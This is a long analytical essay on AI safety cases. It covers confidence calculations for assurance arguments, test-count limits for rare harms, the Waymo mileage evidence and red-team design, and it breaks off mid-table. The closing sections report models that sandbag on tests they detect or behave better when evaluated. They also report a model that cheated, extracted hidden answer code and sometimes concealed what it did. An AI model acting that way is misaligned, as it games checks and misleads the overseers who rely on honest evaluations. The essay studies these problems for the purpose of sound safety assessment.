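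Defenders of the method reply that outsiders who have reasons to succeed should do the searching. In the DeepMind review, the reviewers read the case separately before comparing notes, so that the first opinion voiced wouldn't steer the rest. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case doesn't justify its conclusion. Even so, when they reread their first notes at the end, they found points they hadn't pursued. One was that DeepMind had treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part.

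Outside reviewers also need to know how the developer handled earlier doubts. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, warn that poor records make it possible to game an audit and project false confidence. They propose a standard card for each doubt, or "defeater", to record who raised it, what expertise they had, how they found it, why the developer accepted or dismissed it, and what risk remains. They based the card on 46 papers and tried it on two example systems, but have not yet studied whether it helps reviewers.

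With such records, a reader could distinguish a case that specialists had spent months trying to refute from one that only its own writers had checked, in an afternoon. The cards would still cover only the doubts that somebody had raised. For example, there would have been a card for Anthropic's missing contractor filters only if someone had asked whether the filters were switched on.

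## Whether confidence in a whole argument can be calculated

The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case graded its claims in words and declined to publish numbers. Many other researchers have proposed methods for calculating confidence in a whole argument. An assessor gives each claim at the bottom of the argument a probability, and a fixed rule combines these step by step into one figure for the top-level claim. Critics think this figure is misleading because it looks far more exact than the judgements behind it.

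History offers examples both for and against expressing confidence in numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers were seriously worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that made too little allowance for ignorance.

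### The seven-day claim as a calculation

Barrett and colleagues tried the calculation on their invented cyber-risk case, using the two rules that Assurance 2.0 then offered. The seven-day claim, about detecting a new kind of attack and taking the system offline, has three sub-claims, each with a side-claim of its own, and a further side-claim that no time is lost between stages. The probabilities are illustrative:

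| Component | Probability | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Side-claim for detection | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Side-claim for revision | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The system goes offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Side-claim that drills resemble emergencies | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Side-claim that no time is lost between stages | 0.8 | 0.2 |

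The product rule multiplies the seven probabilities, which gives 0.17, or about 0.2. The sum-of-doubts rule subtracts the total doubt, here 1.5, from one. The result is −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0.

The product rule assumes that the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule does not, although Barrett and colleagues say it does. The argument fails only if at least one component is false, and the chance of that cannot exceed the sum of the components' separate chances of being false. One minus that sum is therefore a lower limit on confidence in the argument, however the components are related. The limit is exact if no two components can fail together. If the doubts overlap completely, confidence in the argument equals confidence in its weakest component, which is 0.6. The same seven figures are therefore compatible with any confidence from 0 to 0.6.

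Even these limits apply to the argument and not strictly to the claim, because the claim can be true even if the argument fails. For example, a developer who took two days to detect an attack could still meet the deadline by revising the safety case in three days.

### What 95% would require

Barrett and colleagues then asked how sure an assessor would have to be of each component to reach 95% overall. If all seven have the same probability p, the two rules give:

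sum of doubts: 7(1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929

product: p^7 = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927

Both rules give about 99.3%. They agree because two components are very unlikely to fail together when the doubt about each is small. In effect, the doubts about the seven components can add up to at most 5%.

The fragment is a small part of one branch of a safety case. For 95% confidence overall, an argument with 100 components would need about 99.95% confidence in each. If each had 99%, multiplying them would give only 37%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify even 99.3% confidence in a claim about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable product. They add that 95% might be far too low for a system that could cause severe harm.

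### A panel of language models

One established way to supply the probabilities at the bottom of the argument is the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the panel's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues lacked the access and time to engage human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 professional roles, such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers varied less between rounds.

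To test the panel, the researchers gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Forecasters had posted the questions after the model's training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It was also wrong more often when its members disagreed, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

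The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the published template for the cyber-risk case would be sustained. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model might evade fine-tuning by scheming, at 19%. Ten repeat runs gave similar estimates.

Repeatability helps an outside reviewer check a developer's figures, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because 50 copies of one model have the same blind spots. Some of the defeaters also have no answer that anyone could check later. One is that evaluators may bias their tasks under pressure, and it is hard to name an event that would disprove this.

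The validation also doesn't cover the probabilities that a safety case needs. The panel favoured moderate figures, whereas the seven-day claim needs figures around 99.3%. If that figure is accurate, about one in 140 such claims should turn out false, so 100 questions could hardly test it. An assessor would need about 427 such claims, all of them true, to show at a 95% confidence level that the panel's 99.3% was not too high. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to do this work for now, perhaps with help from models.

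### Why a more thorough case can score lower

Under both rules, every component that is less than certain lowers the result. If the seven-day argument contained only the three sub-claims, the product would be 0.43. Adding the side-claim for each one lowers it to 0.22, and adding the side-claim about lost time lowers it to 0.17. The developer's monitoring and shutdown procedures are the same in all three versions. Bloomfield and Rushby report 21.8% for this example because their calculation leaves out the side-claim about lost time.

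The least complete version scores highest because the rules treat an unstated assumption as certain. A developer who had to reach a fixed threshold would have a reason to leave assumptions out, which would give reviewers fewer places to look for flaws.

Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by raising the calculated confidence when an argument takes smaller, better-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective. If assessors can adjust the result until it seems reasonable, the calculated confidence still depends on their judgement.

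The calculation also hides how much testing a case contains. With a uniform prior, system B's 6,000 clean tests make it 99.8% probable that the system fails on less than 0.1% of requests like those tested. If a reviewer is 80% sure that the tests represent real use, multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.80. Stopping at 3,000 tests would have given 0.76, and continuing to 60,000 would still give 0.80. A reader who sees only the 0.80 can't tell that nearly all the doubt comes from the side-claim.

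### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

The best-known critique of these calculations is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA report that became a journal article the next year. It examines 12 methods. Five use Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another), six use Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one uses weighted averages. Only two had been assessed empirically. The methods' inventors had usually worked through one example and obtained a plausible figure.

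Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, then looked for variations that would give an implausible result. They found counterexamples to nine of the methods.

One of the nine is a Bayesian network method that Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng proposed in 2012. In their example, engineers argue that a system is safe because they have found and eliminated hazards A and B. The argument depends on the list of hazards being complete. The inventors were 85% confident that it was, and their method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list to 99.9%, and the result rose to 90.0%. They then lowered confidence in the list to 0.01%, meaning that the engineers had almost certainly missed a hazard, and the result fell only to 86.4%.

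All three results fit a simple formula, where s is confidence in the list:

confidence in safety = 0.864 + 0.036 × s

The whole argument depends on the list being complete, yet its completeness can therefore change the answer by at most 3.6 percentage points. A reader could not have seen this from the original figure of 89.5%.

Methods that average confidence across sub-claims have a different weakness. If one sub-claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the average is 72.5%. If the developer splits the first into ten smaller claims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because each part of a divided set of tests would deserve less confidence than the whole. Careful assessors would lower the figures for this reason, but the method doesn't require them to.

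Practitioners are mostly sceptical too. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19, and Barrett and colleagues count 13 of them with negative views of quantified confidence, five with no clear opinion and one with a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to one number, and others doubted that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful probabilities for them. Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory were each named by at most two of the 19 as a way of gaining confidence, so many of these opinions may not come from experience with the methods.

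### Choosing a formula to fit the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of the criticism. They no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use, because both give very low figures for large arguments and largely ignore how the arguments work. Their 2025 method instead chooses a formula according to how the sub-claims support the conclusion. They compare the formulas using three sub-claims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

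| How the sub-claims support the conclusion | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and may be related in any way | One minus the sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All must be true, and are independent | Product | 0.61 |
| All must be true, and each builds on the ones before | Product of conditional probabilities, here 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the possible circumstances | Average | 0.85 |
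| Each supports the same conclusion, and their doubts may overlap completely | Highest of the three | 0.90 |
| Each supports the same conclusion, with independent doubts | One minus the product of doubts | 0.997 |

The results range from 0.55 to 0.997, so the choice of formula can matter more than the probabilities that go into it. A safety case that reports a calculated confidence should state and justify the formula used at each step.

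The formulas that give 0.55 and 0.90 are Fréchet bounds, which are standard results in probability. They are the easiest to defend because they do not assume independence, which is a strong assumption, especially when confidence is low. For example, two sub-claims that each have 49% confidence and support the same conclusion give 74% confidence in it if their doubts are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

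The method handles the counterexample about hazards. In Assurance 2.0, assessors check an argument's logic before they calculate anything, and a list of hazards that is almost certainly incomplete would fail that check. If they calculated anyway, they would multiply by their confidence in the list, and the result would be 89.9% if that confidence were 99.9%, 76.5% if it were 85%, and 0.009% if it were 0.01%.

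But with the new method, adding evidence can still lower the calculated confidence. In one example, Bloomfield and Rushby are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by their 90% confidence in the side-claim that testing and static analysis are diverse and independent enough, which gives about 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone.

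Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. This conclusion seems to result from a flaw in their multiplication, which gives the evidence no credit if the two methods are related. Their own Fréchet bound would still give 95% in that case. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

The weighted average can also overstate confidence. In another example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, a second for 30% and everything else for 10%, with confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three sub-claims. The weighted average is 90.5%, which is reasonable for a single occasion on which only one of these conditions arises. But a system that has to cope with all three during its service life needs all three sub-claims to be true, and if they are independent, the chance of that is about 68%.

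For the seven-day claim, Bloomfield and Rushby choose the formula in which each sub-claim builds on the ones before, because each stage depends on the previous one. The calculation is the same as the product rule, and they consider it exact here because the later sub-claims are worded to assume that the earlier stages have succeeded. Confidence in the claim therefore stays at about 0.2, and a developer needs better evidence or a better system to raise it. For example, a developer whose monitoring relies on reports from companies' security teams might add a second source that watches criminal chat groups. If each source had a 0.6 chance of being adequate and the doubts about them were independent, confidence in detection would rise from 0.6 to 0.84. Confidence in the seven-day claim would rise only from 0.17 to 0.24, so other stages need work too.

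### Figures for comparison

The method's supporters recommend it for comparisons like this one. The slides *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, which describe a software tool for Assurance 2.0, say calculated doubt should be used only to compare arguments and track their strong and weak parts, not to make overall decisions. Barrett and colleagues reached much the same view after their own trial.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with invented probabilities, in which a test oracle judges whether software has passed its tests. An incorrect program would pass 33% of the time, largely because the oracle is poor. If the developer first checks that the specification is clear enough to test against, the figure falls to 13%. But the probability that a passing program is correct rises only from 99.5% to 99.85%, because Bloomfield and Rushby assume that most programs are correct to begin with. Someone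 who looked only at this second probability would see little reason to improve the oracle.

Barrett and colleagues use the figures to decide which defeater to investigate first. For each defeater, they add the probability that it is sound to the confidence the case would gain from refuting it, then divide the sum by the effort required. The doubt about detection scores 1.38 and the one about shutdown scores 0.85, so detection comes first. In this example, the probabilities are about ten times larger than the gains, so the gains hardly affect the ranking unless the team gives them extra weight.

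Comparison alone doesn't tell anyone whether to deploy a system. Bloomfield and Rushby also give a formula for overall risk:

risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose P, the confidence in the argument, is 95%, and the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,700, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. If P were really 98%, the overall risk would be about half as large. Anyone who uses this formula to make a decision therefore needs P to be about right in absolute terms, and assuming that it is goes against the advice on comparison.

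Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives a diagram that rates the calculated confidence, the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of scientific agreement. A short text should explain the ratings and define terms such as "unacceptable risk". They also advise describing a risk as a 10% chance of harm instead of a 90% chance of no harm, since the positive version can encourage people to take risks. In their sample diagram, the calculated confidence is low, as they would expect for a realistic cyber-misuse case, and they think executives would be right to question it. But an executive may not be able to tell whether the rating is low because the system is dangerous or just because the argument is long. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing such diagrams in randomised trials, but report no trial of their own.

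In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) label each claim true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. A claim counts as true or false only if the evidence is consistent, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and its source and methods are trustworthy, unless the developer can justify treating the claim as an assumption. In their example, a tool finds cracks in photographs as well as experts who examine the same photographs, but the experts might find more cracks on site. This one doubt makes the top-level claim uncertain.

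Hafver and colleagues warn that probabilities would suggest more precision than the underlying knowledge supports. Their labels avoid that problem, but a case with one open doubt gets the same verdict as a case with fifty. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, proposes Certus, a method that combines words and calculation. Assessors use phrases such as "very high belief", and a formal language combines these through the argument. The beliefs can also depend on performance indicators, so a rise in failures after deployment could lower confidence in the case. Diemert used several analyses and a case study to evaluate Certus for properties such as stability and sensitivity. A method could have all of these useful properties and still assign "very high belief" to false claims.

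### Checking calculated confidence against outcomes

Graydon and Holloway ask for controlled experiments or historical studies, because a worked example can't show that a method of calculating confidence is reliable. For a historical study, developers would record the formula and the confidence it gives for each claim before deployment, and later check whether the claim was true. If the method is well calibrated, about 90% of the claims given 90% confidence should be true.

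Top-level claims about catastrophe are too few to check stated confidence against outcomes, and the failures that matter may be too rare. Sub-claims are more promising. Unannounced drills and real incidents could show whether a developer can take a system offline within a day. Other results could come from the monitoring that Barrett and colleagues want to use to update confidence after deployment. If 59 unrelated claims rated at 99% all proved true, that would show at a 95% confidence level that such claims are true at least 95% of the time.

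Researchers would have to check the claims themselves and not just count accidents, since a false claim may go unnoticed for years if no attack tests it. They would also need to follow up claims with low ratings, because if developers never deploy systems with low calculated confidence, nobody will find out whether those systems would have been safe.

Researchers could get results sooner by planting known flaws in copies of several safety cases, then asking some teams to calculate confidence and others to review the cases in the usual way. A useful method of calculation would give clearly lower figures to the flawed copies than to the sound ones, and would distinguish them better than the reviewers' unaided judgement did.

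## Whether tests can show that a severe harm is rare enough

Catastrophes are too rare for us to use them to check whether developers' confidence in their safety cases is well calibrated. Their rarity also limits what tests can show before a system is deployed. Suppose an AI system answers a million requests a day and its developer will tolerate one catastrophic failure in a hundred years. The failure rate must be below about 1 in 36.5 billion requests. By the rule of three, supporting that claim at 95% confidence would take about 110 billion tests without a failure.

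Even a developer who could run 110 billion tests would have to show that the tests resembled real use. Faster computers let developers run more tests but do little to make those tests more realistic. As developers become able to run more tests, a larger share of the doubt about a severe harm therefore comes from differences between the tests and real use.

### The limits that engineers found in 1993

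Some equipment on civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours, so aircraft engineers met this problem long before AI developers did. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took the example of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, and testers would have to wait a very long time to see it happen:

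| Copies under test at once | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli point out that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies. A single failure is also weak evidence of the rate. Supporting the target at 95% confidence would take about three times as long as the waits in the table, even if no failures occurred.

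Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the required testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers tested six programs and removed the bugs they found. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued exactly, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. AI developers follow a similar cycle when they find a harmful reply, train the model against it and test again. Their early gains can be large and real, but those gains don't show that the model has reached a very low failure rate.

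In theory, developers can show a tiny failure rate more quickly by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. If three filters each miss 1 harmful request in 1,000, and they fail independently, all three together miss only 1 in a billion. Butler and Finelli rejected this reasoning for programs that separate teams write to do the same job. No feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low rates, and they found the other arguments for assuming it too weak. Independence is probably even harder to justify for filters built on the same language model, because they may miss the same requests. Multiplying was easier to justify at Sizewell B, because its computer-free backup couldn't share a software fault with the primary system.

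Their calculation does make testing practical in one case, when a system rarely has to act. If an input arrives only once a month and testers can simulate one in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. This exception doesn't cover a chatbot that receives a million requests a day.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined evidence from redundancy and good engineering practice as well as tests. Each kind of evidence could show a low failure rate only down to some limit. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these often fell short of what real applications needed by several factors of ten. In a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that this conclusion still held. They also corrected readers who had credited them with a fixed limit,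 such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, explaining that they had meant the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for.

By 2011, computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini thought this shifted the doubt to whether the software that runs the tests and the test oracle, which judges whether each output is correct, can be trusted. Language models illustrate the problem, since a developer can automatically send a model millions of requests but can't have people check all the replies.

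### Testing cars by the mile

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which such a calculation can be compared with what happened later. In their 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their best-known figure, given in the news article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, is that the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

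A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and at the time no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence. This is the same result the aircraft engineers reached. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) noted with disappointment that the RAND researchers mentioned neither of the 1993 papers.

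One operator, Waymo, has now almost covered the distance. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around five American cities. It compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table gives counts calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and adds a row for the deaths expected at the rate used in the RAND calculation.

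| Outcome over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| Deaths | About 3 | No separate figure |

For serious injuries, the evidence is strong. Waymo publishes 95% intervals with its crash rates, calculated by an exact method for rare events. For 3 crashes in 271.3 million miles, the interval is 0.002 to 0.03 crashes per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, more than six times the top of the interval. The comparison is weaker because Waymo did the analysis itself and leaves a crash out of the serious category if it can't obtain the police report.

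The same mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. Cars exactly as dangerous as the RAND benchmark would drive 271 million miles without a death about 5% of the time, so a record with no deaths would be only just convincing. One death would raise the distance needed for the same confidence to about 435 million miles. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

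Outside researchers have checked part of Waymo's record. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million Waymo miles. The rate of crashes involving injuries was 81% lower than for human drivers. The rate of all crashes that people would normally report to the police ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could calculate these rates only because Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage. Other operators don't have to disclose theirs, and without it the public can't turn a count of crashes into a rate.

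Nearly all this evidence came after the cars had started carrying passengers. Waymo calls it retrospective validation and uses a separate safety case to judge when its cars are ready. Learning from use in this way is reasonable when each failure is limited and visible, but not when a harm is so severe that even the first occurrence would be unacceptable.

### How far a clean result can shift belief

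Kaur puts the limit on AI tests in terms of belief. Suppose a reviewer is weighing two possibilities. Either the system fails on a share p1 of requests, which would be unsafe, or it fails on a smaller share p0, which would be acceptable. An unsafe system passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p1)^n, and an acceptable one with probability (1 − p0)^n. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

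likelihood ratio = [(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

By Bayes' theorem, the reviewer multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

If the unsafe rate is 0.001 and the acceptable rate is 0.0005, system A's 60 clean tests give a likelihood ratio of 0.97, and system B's 6,000 give 0.05. A reviewer who began with even odds would put the chance that the system has the unsafe rate at 49% after A's tests and just under 5% after B's. For harms this rare, the ratio depends almost entirely on the number of tests multiplied by the gap between the two rates. If both rates were a hundred times lower, B's 6,000 tests would also give a ratio of 0.97.

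Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. A clean result reaches the ceiling for evidence of safety, and rescoring the same replies cannot raise that ceiling.

Kaur compares finding zero harmful replies with finding one in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. The next table extends this comparison to rarer harms. In each row, the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate.

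| Unsafe rate | No harmful replies in 520 | One harmful reply in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 to 1 for acceptable | 7 to 1 for acceptable |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for acceptable | 1.8 to 1 for acceptable |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for acceptable | 1.5 to 1 for unsafe |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for acceptable | 1.95 to 1 for unsafe |
| 0.001% | 1.003 to 1 for acceptable | 1.99 to 1 for unsafe |

If a harm is common, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure, because an unsafe system would almost certainly have failed at least once. A clean result means very little when the harm is rare, and a single failure then matters more. The two results are equally informative at an unsafe rate of about 0.13%.

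To find where clean results stop being useful, Kaur fixes the likelihood ratio that a reviewer requires, τ, and the largest number of tests anyone could run, N. With r as the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe rate, the boundary is:

lowest unsafe rate that tests can address ≈ −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)]

For 100,000 tests, with r = 1/2 and τ = 1/2, this comes to about 0.000014, or 1 in 72,000. Below that rate, 100,000 clean tests can't halve the odds that the system is unsafe. Halving the odds is a low standard. If a reviewer wanted to cut them by a factor of 100, the boundary would be about 1 in 11,000.

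The required ratio, τ, can be based on the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. If deploying an unsafe system would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, τ is 1/100. Kaur calculates that reaching this ratio takes 915 clean tests for an unsafe rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1%, 92,097 for 0.01% and 921,028 for 0.001%. Because the formula contains the logarithm of τ, these numbers only triple if deploying an unsafe system would be a million times as harmful as a delay. Severity therefore puts the required number of tests out of reach mainly by lowering the rate that people will tolerate.

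The figure of 100,000 tests is an assumption about budgets. A developer with an automatic grader might run ten times as many, which would lower the boundary by a factor of ten. The choice of r matters less, because even if an acceptable system never failed, the number of tests needed would fall by only about half.

All these figures assume that the tests are close to independent. If B's 6,000 requests were 100 versions each of 60 originals, and results for versions of the same original had a correlation of 0.1, B's ratio would rise from 0.05 to between 0.5 and 0.76, turning strong evidence into weak evidence. The exact value depends on the correction used for clustering.

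Kaur also compared these requirements with eight widely used test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven of the eight are large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful replies. None is large enough to meet that standard for a failure rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful replies on a suite the size of AdvBench, and a 12% chance on the largest suite.

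The audit covers only the size of the test suites. Kaur assumed the failure rates. The suites also measure different things, since the largest is a set of multiple-choice questions about safety and the smallest checks whether models refuse harmless requests.

### Why a sharper test beats a larger one

A rare event can become a common one if testers look for it in a different way. An unsafe model might help only 1 ordinary user in a million to build a weapon, yet a skilled attacker with a week to spend might get that help nine times out of ten. Kaur's formula covers this case too, with p1 and p0 as the chances that the attack succeeds against an unsafe system and against an acceptable one. These examples use Kaur's invented rates:

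| Test | Success against an unsafe system | Success against an acceptable system | Odds for acceptable if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 1.3 to 1 |
| One campaign by a discriminating attacker | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| Five campaigns by an undiscriminating attacker | 90% | 85% | 7.6 to 1 |
| Any number of campaigns | 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 |

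One campaign by the discriminating attacker provides as much evidence as about 4,400 of the fixed prompts. It also provides more evidence than five campaigns by an attacker who is equally successful against unsafe systems but succeeds almost as often against acceptable ones. Red teams often report their success rate, but that alone can't distinguish the two attackers.

To use such a test, the developer has to know both success rates. Testers can measure the first on a positive control, a model they know is dangerous. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The second rate is harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable, but an upper limit on it is enough for a cautious calculation.

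Inability arguments rely on the same advantage. A model able to scheme should succeed often on a good test of that ability, so a few failures are informative. The test still has to measure the right ability, and the outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case found only weak evidence that its tests did.

Stricter scoring can also make the event being counted more common. If graders count borderline replies as failures, a test with no failures is evidence against borderline replies as well as severe ones, and a test of feasible size may be enough. The developer then has to explain how borderline replies relate to the severe harm, since a model might produce many borderline replies and no severe ones, or the other way round.

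### Matching the tests to real use

If testers know how their tests differ from real use, they can re-weight the results to match it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises cats correctly 95% of the time and dogs 85% of the time. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. The customer will use the software in Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs. If both testers weighted their results by that ratio, they would both report 90.7%.

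The general formula adds up the failure rate for each kind of request, multiplied by that kind's share of real use:

failure rate in use = Σ (share of use) × (failure rate for that kind)

Re-weighting can correct an average, but it can't make up for missing tests. Suppose 5,900 of system B's 6,000 clean tests were in English and 100 were in Welsh, while Welsh makes up 10% of use. The 100 Welsh tests can't rule out a 3% failure rate in Welsh, which would add 0.3% to the overall rate. The overall bound is about 0.3%, six times the 0.05% that B's developer would like to report. The bound would have stayed at 0.05% if 600 of the tests had been in Welsh, and could have been no lower than 10% if none had.

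Waymo applies the same idea to its human benchmark. Human drivers have about 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates, compared with about 2 in Phoenix. Some streets within each city are also more dangerous than others, so Waymo adjusts the benchmark to match where its own cars drive. It can do this because it knows their routes and police record crash locations.

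For automatic trains, Wiesbrock proposes a full model of the conditions a system will meet, such as weather, track and signals. The model includes the probability of each condition and how the conditions depend on one another, and testers draw their test cases from it. A railway can estimate many of these probabilities from its records. An AI developer can estimate some of the probabilities for its own system from logs of past requests, but the logs are a poor basis for these estimates in three situations.

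Hostile users look for requests that make the system fail and use the ones that work, so no fixed set of weights can represent them. Suppose a weakness would affect 1 ordinary request in 100,000. System B's 6,000 tests would have a 94% chance of missing it. If someone then published a method for exploiting the weakness and 1 request in 1,000 came to use that method, the resulting failure rate would rise a hundredfold without any change to the system.

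AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are difficult to test for different reasons. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, and argued that the properties of agents weaken all eight. Each output becomes the input for the next step, so an early mistake can lead the agent into situations that no tester sampled. The agent also chooses its own sources and tools as it works. Even if its steps failed independently, an agent with a 0.1% chance of error at each step would make at least one error in about 5% of 50-step tasks. Testers who sampled only single steps would have no direct evidence about how errors build up.

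Systems also change after their tests. Developers announce some of these changes as updates, but an agent that keeps memories between tasks can start to behave differently without an update. Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support broad claims about such systems. They think narrower claims are still possible, for instance about an agent that is confined to a defined mission, with software enforcing certain rules while it runs. They also want the evidence to have an expiry condition and someone to take responsibility for the remaining doubt.

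### Models that recognise a test

AI models, unlike cars and trains, may behave better because someone is testing them. Kaur notes that researchers have shown that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and observed that the model was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

This could reverse the meaning of a clean result. Suppose an unsafe system would fail on 1 real request in 1,000 but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. It would have a 55% chance of passing all of system B's 6,000 tests. An acceptable system that fails on 1 request in 2,000 and does not hide it would have only a 5% chance. B's clean result would then favour the unsafe system by about 11 to 1. How much this should worry a reviewer depends on how plausible such an unsafe system was before testing,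 but passing more tests of the same kind would favour it even more strongly.

Using a more sensitive test is also a less effective shortcut when the model can recognise that it is being tested. If a red team succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model built for practice, but only 45% of the time against a real dangerous model that often notices the test, a failed campaign favours safety by about 1.6 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The extra evidence from skilled attackers therefore depends on how closely the practice model resembles the real one.

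METR drew a similar lesson from GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on tasks and sometimes concealed what it had done. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might become more concerned if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

Cheating also spoiled METR's measurement of what the model could do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, judged by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored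 these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
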